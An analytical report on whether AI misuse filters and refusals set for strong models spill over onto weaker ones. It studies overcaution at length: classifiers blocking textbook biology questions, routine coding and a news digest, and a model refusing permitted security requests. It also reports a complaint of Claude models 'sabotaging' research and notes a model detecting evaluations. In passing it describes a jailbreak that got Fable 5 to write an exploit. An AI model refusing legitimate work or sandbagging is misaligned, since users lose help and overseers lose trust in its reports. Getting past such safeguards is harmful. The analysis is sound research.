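In 2025, OpenAI treated its smaller models similarly to how Anthropic later treated Sonnet 5. That April, OpenAI published a single system card for o3, its strongest reasoning model at the time, and the cheaper o4-mini. It concluded that neither model reached the "High" threshold in its safety policy for biological and chemical, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement risks. It still added a new monitor for biological and chemical threats to both models, using another AI model that read conversations and could block answers.

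Neither model had crossed the threshold, so OpenAI's decision was a precaution for both rather than a restriction placed on o4-mini because o3 was dangerous. The two models were also fairly close in ability. But a developer that launches two models together with one shared monitor has little occasion to ask whether the cheaper model needs it.

There is less evidence about the current generation. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol similarly, which could make them refuse in similar ways. Similar training doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Sol has the same classifiers or cut-offs as GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI can set those separately.

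One outside observation suggests that an earlier Sol model had lighter filters than Anthropic's models. In July 2026, thezvi noted that Sol's classifiers never triggered on the benchmark where the rate of classifier triggers fell from 42% to 5% with Opus 5. OpenAI may have been less strict, had classifiers that were better at recognising harmless work, or relied more on other measures, such as account checks. The observation predates GPT-6.2 Sol, and OpenAI may have changed the settings since.

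Google has separated its models mainly by who can use them. It first limited Gemini 4 Carbon to selected defenders, so it could adjust Carbon's guardrails without restricting users of the weaker Gemini 4 Argon. Delaying a strong model's wider release is a simple way to avoid spillover, because the precaution applies to access rather than to a component both models share.

Google's approach to testing its cheaper Flash models and stronger Pro models is clearer than its filter settings for them. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, meaning the model might soon approach a dangerous level of ability. But Google DeepMind's researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to develop the cyber-misuse probes that Kramár and colleagues describe, possibly because experiments on a smaller model cost less. The choice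 therefore isn't evidence that Google considered Flash dangerous, and the results don't show whether Google's products block the same share of requests with Flash as with Pro.

### Lighter testing for weaker models

Developers usually test a new model less thoroughly if it is weaker than one they have already assessed. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran only automated biology tests because the model didn't advance the frontier. It didn't have experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and it didn't run uplift trials, which compare people working with the model to people working without it. It also didn't run dedicated tests for chemical weapons.

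Expert sessions and trials are expensive, so a company has good reason to reserve them for its most dangerous model. But without them, it is harder to fit safeguards to a weaker model. Automated tests can show that Sonnet 5 scores below Mythos 5, but they are less useful for estimating how much Sonnet 5 would actually help an attacker, which Anthropic would need to know to justify a lighter filter. A company without this evidence will tend to keep a stronger model's safeguards, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.6.

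The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice allows a similar shortcut. Published in July 2025, it is a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already been through a full risk assessment or was on the market before the code appeared. The developer makes this judgment separately for each type of systemic risk, so a model could qualify for biology but not for cybersecurity.

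To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm, and know of no other differences that would increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to bring in the independent outside evaluators it would normally need for that risk.

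For example, a developer that had fully assessed its top model could release a smaller one in the same family without paying for a second outside evaluation. Compared with Opus 4.8 on the tests in Anthropic's system card, Sonnet 5 looks like a plausible candidate for this, apart from two unusually good results on OSS-Fuzz.

The code's shortcut reduces the developer's testing. The code doesn't require the developer to give the smaller model the same filters, but it may give the developer a reason to do so. Safety measures are among the differences that count, so a developer that removes a filter from the smaller model has to consider whether the model is still as safe as the reference. It doesn't have to consider this if it keeps the same filter. A developer that wants a lighter filter may need to do more of the testing that the shortcut was meant to save, even if the smaller model is much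 less capable.

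## What measurements and incidents show

Developers' descriptions of their filters rarely include how often the filters stop ordinary work. The evidence on that comes from a handful of tests and a larger number of complaints, most of which consist of little more than an error message and the name of a model. Four questions help to judge whether a case involves spillover:

1. Which model did the safeguard restrict?
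2. Did anyone try the same request on another model?
3. Did the developer confirm the cause?
4. What else could explain the result, such as over-refusal, a cloud platform's filter or a flag on the account?

Trying the same request on another model is usually the most useful step. If a smaller model blocks a request that would be dangerous only with a much stronger model's help, the two models may share a restriction. If the smaller model answers, they probably don't, at least for that request.

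### The same tasks on Fable 5 and Opus 5

When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it published how often classifiers had intervened while different models worked on the same tasks. The tasks came from Frontier-Bench v0.1, a set of 74 hard problems in a command-line environment, many of them in science and engineering. The scores are averages over five attempts at each problem.

| Model | Calls to the model that classifiers flagged | Attempts with at least one flag | Average score |
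|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 33.7% |
| Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |

The tasks were legitimate technical work, so nearly all of these flags were probably false positives. Flagged calls went to Opus 4.8, which scored only 18.7% on its own. This may explain part of Fable 5's low score.

All of Fable 5's flagged calls fell within 26% of its attempts, so those attempts must have averaged at least twice as many calls as the others. Long attempts give a classifier more chances to trigger, and a flagged passage that stays in the conversation can trigger it again. A strict filter may therefore most affect the people who give the model its longest tasks.

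Anthropic predicted in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that the classifiers would intervene about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. The benchmark results fit this prediction, with interventions falling 85% when counted by attempt and 88% when counted by call. Opus 5 had most of Fable 5's cyber rules, yet its users would have had harmless work blocked far less often.

Anthropic also measured how many harmful cybersecurity requests each model's deployed filter caught. The filters on Fable 5 and Opus 5 caught far more than those on earlier models below Fable. This suggests Anthropic had not extended Fable 5's filter to its older models in the six weeks after the launch.

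These results count against the idea that Anthropic gives every model the strictness of its strongest one. But Anthropic published no flag rate for the less capable Sonnet 5, which it also ran on Frontier-Bench and which scored 17%. That rate would have been more useful for detecting spillover, because the evidence that Sonnet 5 needed its cyber blocks is weaker than the evidence for Opus 5.

### Exam questions in biology

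Fable 5's biology filter drew complaints as soon as the model came out. When a writer for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", the question triggered a switch to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got the writer a normal answer. A filter can change within days, so any measurement describes it only at the time of testing.

For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous tester gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 questions during the launch week. The tester took the questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and asked each one in a separate Claude Code session.

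| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Total | 43 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

One blocked question was about natural selection among giraffes, and another was about how long muscles take to rebuild an energy store after hard exercise. Neither answer would help anyone make a weapon. The filter seems to have reacted to the subject more than to the danger, although the gap between the high-school biology and virology results is small enough to be chance. The tester also used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample.

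The difference between the two models is much too large to be chance. Because the sessions were separate, an earlier message could not have caused it. A fault in Claude Code is also unlikely, since the tester used the same software for both models. Anthropic had also said publicly that Fable 5's biology filter was broad. So the restriction applied to the strongest public model but not to the next one down. Opus 4.8 answered even the virology questions, and with no blocks in 120 tries, its true block rate on questions like these was probably below 3%.

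Claude Code returned an error for each block in this test and did not switch to Opus 4.8. The tester warned that one such error could stop a larger job involving several agents.

A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows that Fable 5 had a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, the test in which a model rebuilds a compiled program, so the zero for computer security doesn't mean that its cyber filter was lenient. The filter apparently reacted to practical work with software but not to textbook knowledge, whereas the biology filter blocked textbook knowledge too.

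Other developers' safeguards, like Anthropic's, also block routine biology requests. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* summarises the company's earlier benchmark, BiosecBench-Refusal, which mixes routine research requests with "red-team" requests that conceal a biological danger. The APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse the routine requests more often than the dangerous ones.

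This is strong evidence that the safeguards were poorly targeted but weak evidence of spillover, because LatchBio's summary compares developers rather than model tiers from the same developer. The researchers also couldn't separate classifiers from other safeguards, because the APIs reported every kind of block in much the same way.

LatchBio then tested six open classifiers on their own, using 33 red-team tasks and 40 routine ones. Llama Guard 4, which did best, caught 76% of the red-team tasks but refused 55% of the routine ones. Nemotron accepted 88% of the routine tasks but caught only 9% of the red-team ones. Five of the six classifiers refused a routine request for a *Salmonella* engineering toolkit, and five refused a request for a gene drive meant to control malaria. LatchBio suspects that disease names triggered the refusals.

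Most of these classifiers were not made for difficult biology, and none is the filter Anthropic uses. But if commercial filters share the weakness, a developer can't fix it by adjusting strictness for each model. In LatchBio's test, one classifier, Shieldstral, gave routine tasks an average danger score about fourteen times higher than red-team tasks, so no cut-off could have made it accurate on any model.

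### Sonnet 5's own refusals

A model can also become stricter without any change to its filters. Before releasing Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran its Claude Code test of 61 malicious and 61 permitted cybersecurity requests with the system prompt on and the classifiers off.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% |
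| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |
| Mythos Preview | 96.21% | 89.16% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% |

Sonnet 5 was much better than Sonnet 4.6 at refusing malicious requests, but it failed to complete about 52 of its 610 runs of permitted requests, compared with about 16 for the older model. Anthropic ran each request ten times, so four requests that Sonnet 5 always refused could account for the whole difference. It is therefore uncertain how much more often Sonnet 5 would fail to complete permitted requests in ordinary use.

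People who switched from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 for security work faced both a classifier that blocked more and a model that refused more. A user who reports only that "Sonnet got stricter" could be describing either change.

The refusals are unlikely to have come from Mythos 5, which completed almost every permitted request. Mythos Preview was even more cautious than Sonnet 5, so a training method Anthropic used for both may have contributed. But Anthropic hasn't said so, and Sonnet 5 was too cautious in other fields as well. In ordinary chat, its extra refusals were concentrated on questions about explosives, including harmless ones about safety procedures and regulations. Through the API, Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, while the stronger Opus 5 later refused 0.09%.

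### Security researchers blocked in early April

On 6 April 2026, PiunikaWeb reported that Claude Code had begun to block security work it had allowed a few days before. Tim Becker, who develops exploits, tried to resume several sessions and got the same error about "violative cyber content" each time. Once a conversation contained something the filter flagged, even a simple follow-up message could fail, and researchers had to start again. Claude Code also gave an error when a developer known as Theo asked it to analyse its own source code.

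PiunikaWeb doesn't name the model. It can't have been Opus 4.7, which Anthropic didn't release until 16 April, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.6 is the most likely candidate, since gentic.news had already advised researchers blocked by Opus 4.6 to switch to Sonnet. Whichever model it was, users were running into cyber blocks at least ten days before the Opus 4.7 trial began.

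Anthropic confirmed the general cause on its help page, where it said it was introducing new cyber protections and warned that they could flag legitimate work. Nobody in PiunikaWeb's coverage retried a blocked session on another model, so the reports don't show whether the protections applied there too.

The timing is consistent with the blocks being a trial for the stronger Mythos Preview, but they may also have been appropriate for Opus 4.6 itself. That model was capable at security work and had found the Firefox crashes that Anthropic later used to test newer models.

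### Opus 4.7 and the advice to use Sonnet

The complaints about Opus 4.7 contain better comparisons between models. Many came from users of Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies. One was building a web calculator, and another, who was writing a work scheduler for an assembly line, found that even the message "hello!" was blocked.

In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, a staff member said the errors came from Anthropic's filter, which was stricter on Opus 4.7 than on Opus 4.6 and checked the whole conversation and codebase. That would explain why "hello!" was blocked. The staff member suggested using Opus 4.6 or GPT-5. In another thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, staff reported many false positives on legitimate code. They advised users to switch to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Sonnet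 4.6, and suggested excluding files on subjects such as login systems, encryption and networking from what the model reads.

This advice suggests that Sonnet 4.6 didn't have the same blocks as Opus 4.7. But it was a prediction, and nobody in the thread reported back after trying Sonnet. The evidence that Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.7 is stronger, because one user had worked on the same project with Opus 4.6 for weeks without trouble.

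The same user later blamed "user error" for an earlier report of being unable to return to Opus 4.6, which read alone could suggest that the block had spread to the older model. Other reports have similar weaknesses. One bug report mixes up two models, identifying its model as "claude-opus-4-5 (opus 4.7)". Another user suspected a fault in Cursor, because the errors appeared when the agent tried to open a file or ask a question. A third thought that Opus 4.7 had been right to stop, since the project could have looked like an attempt to add bias to a system. The work went through after that user added a short explanation of its purpose.

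The Claude app gave at least one user a similar way to continue a blocked conversation. flyingpenguin's *Claude Opus 4.7 Chokes, Ignores Memory and Burns Tokens* reports that Opus 4.7 stopped a conversation about the history of ideas on intelligence after the author uploaded a cartoon from an 1840 anti-slavery almanac. The only way to continue that the app offered was to switch to Sonnet, which then replied. The author could reproduce the problem but could not identify its cause. A historical cartoon has no obvious connection with cybersecurity, so another filter may have been responsible.

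### What complaint counts can show

In April 2026, users filed more than 30 reports on GitHub, where Claude Code's developers track bugs, about policy blocks on apparently harmless content. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarizes reporting by The Register, adds that such complaints had risen steeply since October 2025.

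The count of complaints is not adjusted for the number of people using Claude Code. If that number grew quickly over those months, complaints would have risen even with an unchanged filter. Press coverage also prompts people to report problems they would otherwise have ignored, and several reports can describe the same fault. But most people who are blocked never file a report, so the true number of blocks was much higher than 30.

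The examples also point to several different causes. Users reported blocks on Russian prompts, teaching material for a cybersecurity lab and computational structural biology. New cyber safeguards are an unlikely explanation for the structural biology blocks, and Anthropic had already had weapons filters on some models for almost a year. One user complained that an approved exemption didn't work when they called Claude through the API. That could be an account problem, since an approval covers only one organisation's ID. Some of the month's blocks began before Opus 4.7 existed, so the total can't be used to measure the effect of that model's filter.

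Users were also complaining at the time that Claude's work had become worse. According to Axios, a senior director at the chip company AMD wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Anthropic investigated and traced the reports to the lower reasoning setting, the caching bug and the length limit in Claude Code. None of these was a safety filter or affected the API. The users were right that something had changed, but a drop in quality is poor evidence that a safeguard has been added.

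### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government placed export controls on both. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad, from using the models. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

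When Anthropic restored access, it explained that the government had acted after learning of a report on the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and, in one case, written a demonstration exploit.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government, Amazon and other partners. The other models it tested, all of which could produce the same demonstration, included:

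- **Anthropic:** Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- **Moonshot:** Kimi K2.7

Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not unlocked any ability unique to its Mythos-class models. In its view, the researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that it would normally have blocked only because of its wide safety margin.

The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on 26 June, for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the technique.

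That classifier also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often, which fits the lower debugging score in Mercor's retest. Anthropic described the classifier only as a change to Fable 5. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could write the same demonstration. A user could therefore lose Fable 5's help with a harmless bug, while someone who wanted that exploit could still have got it from a cheaper model. This is the reverse of spillover, because Anthropic restricted its strongest model over something its weaker models could also do.

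The new classifier may still be useful. Anthropic's comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Someone using the same technique on a different target might have gotten much more dangerous output from Fable 5, which Haiku 4.5 could not have matched.

The comparison also came from a company that wanted its products back on sale and had good reason to show that the bypass was minor. Anthropic didn't publish how often each model succeeded or how much prompting it needed. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Their assessment covers how well the safeguards resist attackers and doesn't measure how many harmless requests they stop.

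When the government acted, the industry had no common scale for the seriousness of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed one with four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The proposal counts weaker AI models as existing tools. The demonstration in Amazon's report would therefore score low on the first criterion, because Haiku 4.5 could produce it too.

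The suspension also left gaps in the evidence about other models. While testing Sonnet 5, Anthropic had to leave Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of a new evaluation on tracking and surveillance and a contest in which outside experts attacked several models.

### A news digest that Sonnet 5 blocked

Sonnet 5 came out on the day the controls ended, with cyber blocks that Sonnet 4.6 almost certainly didn't have. The blocks affected users including Mike Loukides, who writes about technology trends for O'Reilly Radar. He had written a "skill", a reusable set of instructions, that told Claude to read roughly a dozen technology news sites and list the day's most important articles. He had used it daily for a couple of months when it stopped working. According to the error message, Sonnet 5's safeguards had flagged the request, and he could apply for verified access.

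In another session, Loukides asked Claude what had gone wrong. Claude pointed to the skill's descriptions of three sites, in particular the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in its description of Hacker News. Claude had written that description when it helped create the skill. Loukides replaced the wording, but the original session still returned the error whatever he typed, even when he asked it to save the corrected file to his GitHub account. In a new session, Sonnet 5 ran the edited skill without trouble.

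| Model | Session | Skill's wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Original | Original | Blocked |
| Haiku | New | Original | Worked |
| Sonnet 5 | Original | Edited | Blocked |
| Sonnet 5 | New | Edited | Worked |

This is the best-documented user report. The error message names the model and confirms that its safeguards caused the block, so neither over-refusal nor a cloud platform's filter can explain it. Loukides also tried the same skill on a cheaper model, and a very similar skill worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well.

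He did not test the original wording in a new Sonnet 5 session. He changed both the model and the session when he moved to Haiku, and both the session and the wording before Sonnet 5 worked again, so something else in the original conversation could have caused the block. Claude's explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because a model has no direct information about why a separate classifier made a decision.

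Sonnet 5 most likely had a filter that Haiku either lacked or had in a looser form. This inference helps clarify Haiku's cyber safeguards, which Anthropic's documentation leaves unclear. Loukides assumed that Opus and Fable would have blocked the skill too, but he didn't try them.

The case also shows that the copied setting on Sonnet 5 could block legitimate work, since the task that failed had no offensive purpose. Loukides doesn't say which model he used in the earlier months. If it was Sonnet 4.6, the arrival of Sonnet 5 would explain why a skill that had worked every day suddenly stopped working.

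### Complaints of sabotage

Some restrictions produce no error message. In November 2026, Pietro Schirano, a developer who lists past contract work for Anthropic, complained that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when he used them for machine-learning research. He was so frustrated that he wrote a skill to send such work to other models, including OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied that the company doesn't "degrade answers about AI research at serving time", but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills, including kernel work, during training (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*).

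The reply rules out something like June's hidden safeguard, which would have acted while Fable 5 was answering. It also confirms that the developer limited a skill in training, which is very hard to detect because the result looks the same as a skill the model never learned well. By contrast, a classifier leaves a stop reason in the API's response, and users can see a refusal in the model's answer.

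Schirano complained about Claude models in general, while Anthropic confirmed the limit only for Fable 5.2. He compared them with other companies' models, not with a weaker Claude, so his experience isn't evidence of whether the limit also applied to weaker Claude models. Ordinary mistakes and too much caution could also look like sabotage to someone who already suspects it. Spillover could occur if Anthropic used the same restricted training for a cheaper model, but there is no evidence that it has.

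### No confirmed case of a misapplied filter

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that it put a stronger model's filter on a smaller model by mistake. The nearest confirmed case is the length limit for Opus 4.7, which was a style instruction, not a safety filter. It shows that a setting meant for one model can reach others and go unnoticed for days.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. Companies use status pages mainly to report outages, and a mistaken block isn't an outage. The system still returns a valid response, so monitoring tools may register nothing unusual. Status pages may also leave out the cause of the problems they do record. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) covers an incident on 25 April that lasted about 50 minutes and affected the app, the API, Claude Code and Cowork. It gives no cause, and the entry could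 look much the same whether the fault was in a server or a filter.

Detailed postmortems are rarer, and companies tend to write them about problems that many customers have noticed. A filter that wrongly blocked a few security questions on a small model might never attract that much attention. The developer could fix it without an announcement, and affected users would see only that their requests worked again.

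A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose there is an even chance that such a mistake has happened at least once, and a one in ten chance that the developer would have published it in a form that outsiders could find. Both numbers are guesses. Finding no published case then lowers the probability that it has happened from 50% to about 47%:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

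## Should safeguards follow a model's capability?

Every misuse classifier misses some dangerous requests and blocks some harmless ones, and moving the cut-off to reduce one error increases the other. Loukides, whose news digest Sonnet 5 blocked, explains this with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), a curve that plots the share of dangerous items a classifier catches against the share of harmless ones it flags. The only way to be sure of catching every dangerous request is to block everything. A better classifier improves the whole curve, but the developer still has to choose a point on it, and the best point depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

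### Deriving the cut-off

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Let C be the cost of blocking a harmless request, and let H be the harm that answering a harmful one adds beyond what the person could do with other tools. If the developer answers, the expected harm is pH. If it blocks, the expected cost is (1 − p)C, because a block costs something only when the request was harmless. Blocking is the better choice when

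pH > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(H + C) > C, so the developer should block when

p > C ÷ (C + H)

For an example with invented numbers, let C = 1, so that losses are measured in wrongly blocked requests. If H is 999 for a strong model, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.001. If H is 9 for a weaker model, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1.

| Chance that the request is harmful | Expected harm if the strong model answers | Expected harm if the weak model answers | Expected cost of blocking | Better choice |
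|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.0045 | 1.00 | Answer on both |
| 2% | 19.98 | 0.18 | 0.98 | Block on the strong model only |
| 30% | 299.7 | 2.7 | 0.70 | Block on both |

A developer that applies the strong model's cut-off of 0.001 to the weak model wrongly blocks every request with a probability of harm between 0.001 and 0.1. Out of 1,000 requests with a 2% chance of harm, about 20 will be harmful. Blocking all 1,000 on the weak model prevents only 20 × 9 = 180 units of harm and loses 980 units of benefit from the harmless requests. On the strong model, the same blocks prevent 19,980 units of harm.

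Fallback makes sense when the chance that a request is harmful is above the strong model's cut-off but below the weak one's. In the earlier example of a million requests, about one blocked request in 190 (0.5%) was harmful. That is between the two cut-offs, so the developer would do best to block a typical request of this kind on the strong model and let the weak one answer it.

### What the rule assumes

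The best cut-off depends only on the ratio of H to C, so it would stay the same if a weaker model were less useful to attackers and to everyone else in the same proportion. The case for looser safeguards on weaker models therefore depends on harm falling faster than usefulness. This seems to happen with writing exploits. Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits in tests where Mythos 5 produced many, but it was useful enough to be the default model on two of Anthropic's plans.

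The rule also requires a good estimate of p, and a classifier's score isn't automatically a probability. Even a perfect reading of the text may not be enough to estimate p. According to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. Checking a user's identity and work can improve the estimate, which a stricter cut-off can't do. The same text could also have a different p on different models, since serious attackers will probably prefer the strongest model they can get.

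H varies from request to request, even on one model. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compares two nearly identical questions about making software start automatically. The researchers' experts rated the one about a Windows computer as low risk and quite common among legitimate users, and the one about a Cisco network device as medium risk and quite uncommon. The researchers, most of them at the security company Irregular, also note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage. Average harm therefore depends heavily on rare events that are hard to predict. When H is much larger than C, a tenfold error in H changes the cut-off almost tenfold.

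C also varies. A block does little harm if another model answers at once. It can do much more harm if it interrupts an automated agent cleaning up after a break-in, because the agent may fail without alerting anyone and leave the system exposed.

Finally, the rule applies to one request at a time. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes scientists who hid the purpose of their work from Claude's safeguards. In biology, a single request can look legitimate even when it is part of a dangerous project. A developer that sets a good cut-off for single requests still needs to look for patterns across requests.

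### Uplift depends on what else exists

H includes only the harm that blocking an answer would prevent. Suppose a harmful answer leads to 45 units of damage, but four in five attackers would find equally good help elsewhere if the developer blocked them. The block then prevents 9 units on average, so H is 9.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies a similar subtraction to a whole product. The developer estimates the risk without its AI assistant from the time it would take someone to cause the harm and the number of people willing to spend that time. It then estimates the risk with an unprotected assistant and how much its safeguards reduce that risk. The uplift is the remaining risk minus the risk without the assistant. On this approach, an alternative that takes an attacker much longer doesn't help them as much, even if it eventually gives the same result.

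Anthropic applies the idea of uplift in the draft scale for jailbreaks that it proposed after the June export controls. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Reviewers add up a jailbreak's scores on the four criteria. But if the first criterion, capability gain, scores zero, they stop and assign CJS-0, however easily others could find or use the technique.

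Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak used this way today would score zero, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

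With H = 0, the cut-off becomes C ÷ C = 1, so there is no reason to block. The scale measures jailbreaks and doesn't set filters, but the same reasoning applies to filters. A block that made sense when a model came out can become unnecessary as other tools improve, even if the model never changes. A developer that estimates uplift only at launch will probably end up with a filter that is too strict.

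The draft also allows for the calculated level being too low. Reviewers can set the final level above it but not below it. They might raise the level if even a narrow or unreliable jailbreak had exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic follows similar reasoning when it says it aims to block Fable 5 only from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. It thinks Fable should be free to find and fix flaws that many models can already find. It cites the security community's long-held view, shared by the US government, that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find flaws and report them responsibly. Anthropic still blocks automatic exploit generation, even for known flaws, because an attacker can build an exploit from a public report or a patch before everyone has installed the fix.

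### Harms that grow with capability

Two abilities that sound similar can grow at very different rates. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports how three models performed with their safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: trials with at least some success | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: times the model took control of what the program does next | 4 | 13 | 17 |
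| Firefox: attempts that gave a full exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The three models are about equally good at finding flaws, but the Mythos models are much better at exploiting them. This is a reason to filter exploits more strictly for Mythos 5.1 than for Opus 5, but there is little reason to do the same for finding flaws. This fits Anthropic's decision to let both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 search source code while blocking exploits.

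A weaker model can also become dangerous without its developer intending it. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks and considers its gains in this area a by-product of general improvement. Opus 5 is still far better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits. The developer therefore has to estimate H again for each new model, even if the model's name and price suggest the same kind of product as before.

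Other harms depend much less on capability. Sexual images of children are equally harmful on every model, so H is always high, and almost no one has a legitimate reason to upload them, so C is very low. The same strict filter therefore makes sense for all models. Conversations about suicide also need care on every tier, since a weak model may be more likely than a strong one to respond badly. Anthropic ran its child safety and self-harm tests on Sonnet 5 even though it skipped the expert biology sessions.

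Ransomware falls in between. A stronger model can write more effective ransomware, but even crude versions cause damage, and few people have a good reason to need the code. Anthropic's list of prohibited uses mostly covers work like this, which helps attackers far more than defenders. A low C can justify strict blocks on a small model even when H is modest. Fraud needs even less technical ability, since a small model can write a convincing scam message. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover scams that involve no malware, so any limits on those have to come from other safeguards.

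### The case for strict safeguards on weaker models

Developers may underestimate a weak model because they usually test it less. Anthropic ran the exploit test on Sonnet 5 with the benchmark's standard software and didn't build a custom setup to raise its score. The model also showed signs of detecting that it was being tested much more often than earlier models did. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on its behavior, but a model that acts differently in tests could have capabilities its scores don't reflect.

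This uncertainty is a good reason for a lower cut-off, but not necessarily one as low as the strong model's. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that H is 9 for its weak model but thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is as dangerous as the strong one, with H at 999. The average is 108, which gives a cut-off of 1 ÷ 109, or about 0.009. This is about eleven times stricter than 0.1 and nine times looser than 0.001. Anthropic is similarly cautious in biology, applying the protections for known weapons to Sonnet 5 while admitting that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold.

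Better tools can also make a weak model more dangerous. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that skilled attackers had combined several models into capable systems long before Fable or Mythos existed. In Anthropic's exploit tests, simply prompting Sonnet 5 to keep trying when it stopped early raised its average from 3.96 to 4.18 steps out of 16. Sonnet 5 still produced no complete exploit, but a determined attacker could use much better tools than a repeated prompt.

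SANS nevertheless thinks the June restrictions probably hurt defenders more than attackers, because many defenders can't build such systems and rely on one good model. An attacker can also use the same tools with an unrestricted model, which raises the baseline against which the restricted model's uplift is measured. Better tools justify a stricter filter only if they help the restricted model more than they help the alternatives.

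Linder and colleagues warn that attackers can divide harmful work into small requests that look harmless, and the same problem can arise when the work is spread across several models. A lower cut-off on the weak model is a poor defence, because the developer would have to block a great deal of ordinary work to stop these requests. The researchers recommend adding controls that check many requests together. A developer could run these across all its models without making any single filter stricter.

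Blocking a request on a strong model may just send the user to the next model down. For example, Fable passes flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so what a blocked attacker can do depends on Opus 4.8's safeguards. If Opus 4.8 offers more help than other companies' models, that is a reason to limit it strictly. If it doesn't, blocked attackers can move to a competitor, and strict limits mostly burden Opus 4.8's harmless users. The cut-off also doesn't have to change just because more harmful requests arrive. If p is higher for those requests and the classifier's estimates reflect this, the existing cut-off will block more of them.

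A single policy is also easier to test and explain. Linder and colleagues rate a request by its contribution to an attack, the harm that could follow, the expertise the answer shows, the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. None of these ratings depends on the model, so a developer can write the policy before the model exists. Consistent rules would help users too. Loukides complains that people can't know in advance what is allowed, and separate rules for each model could make this worse.

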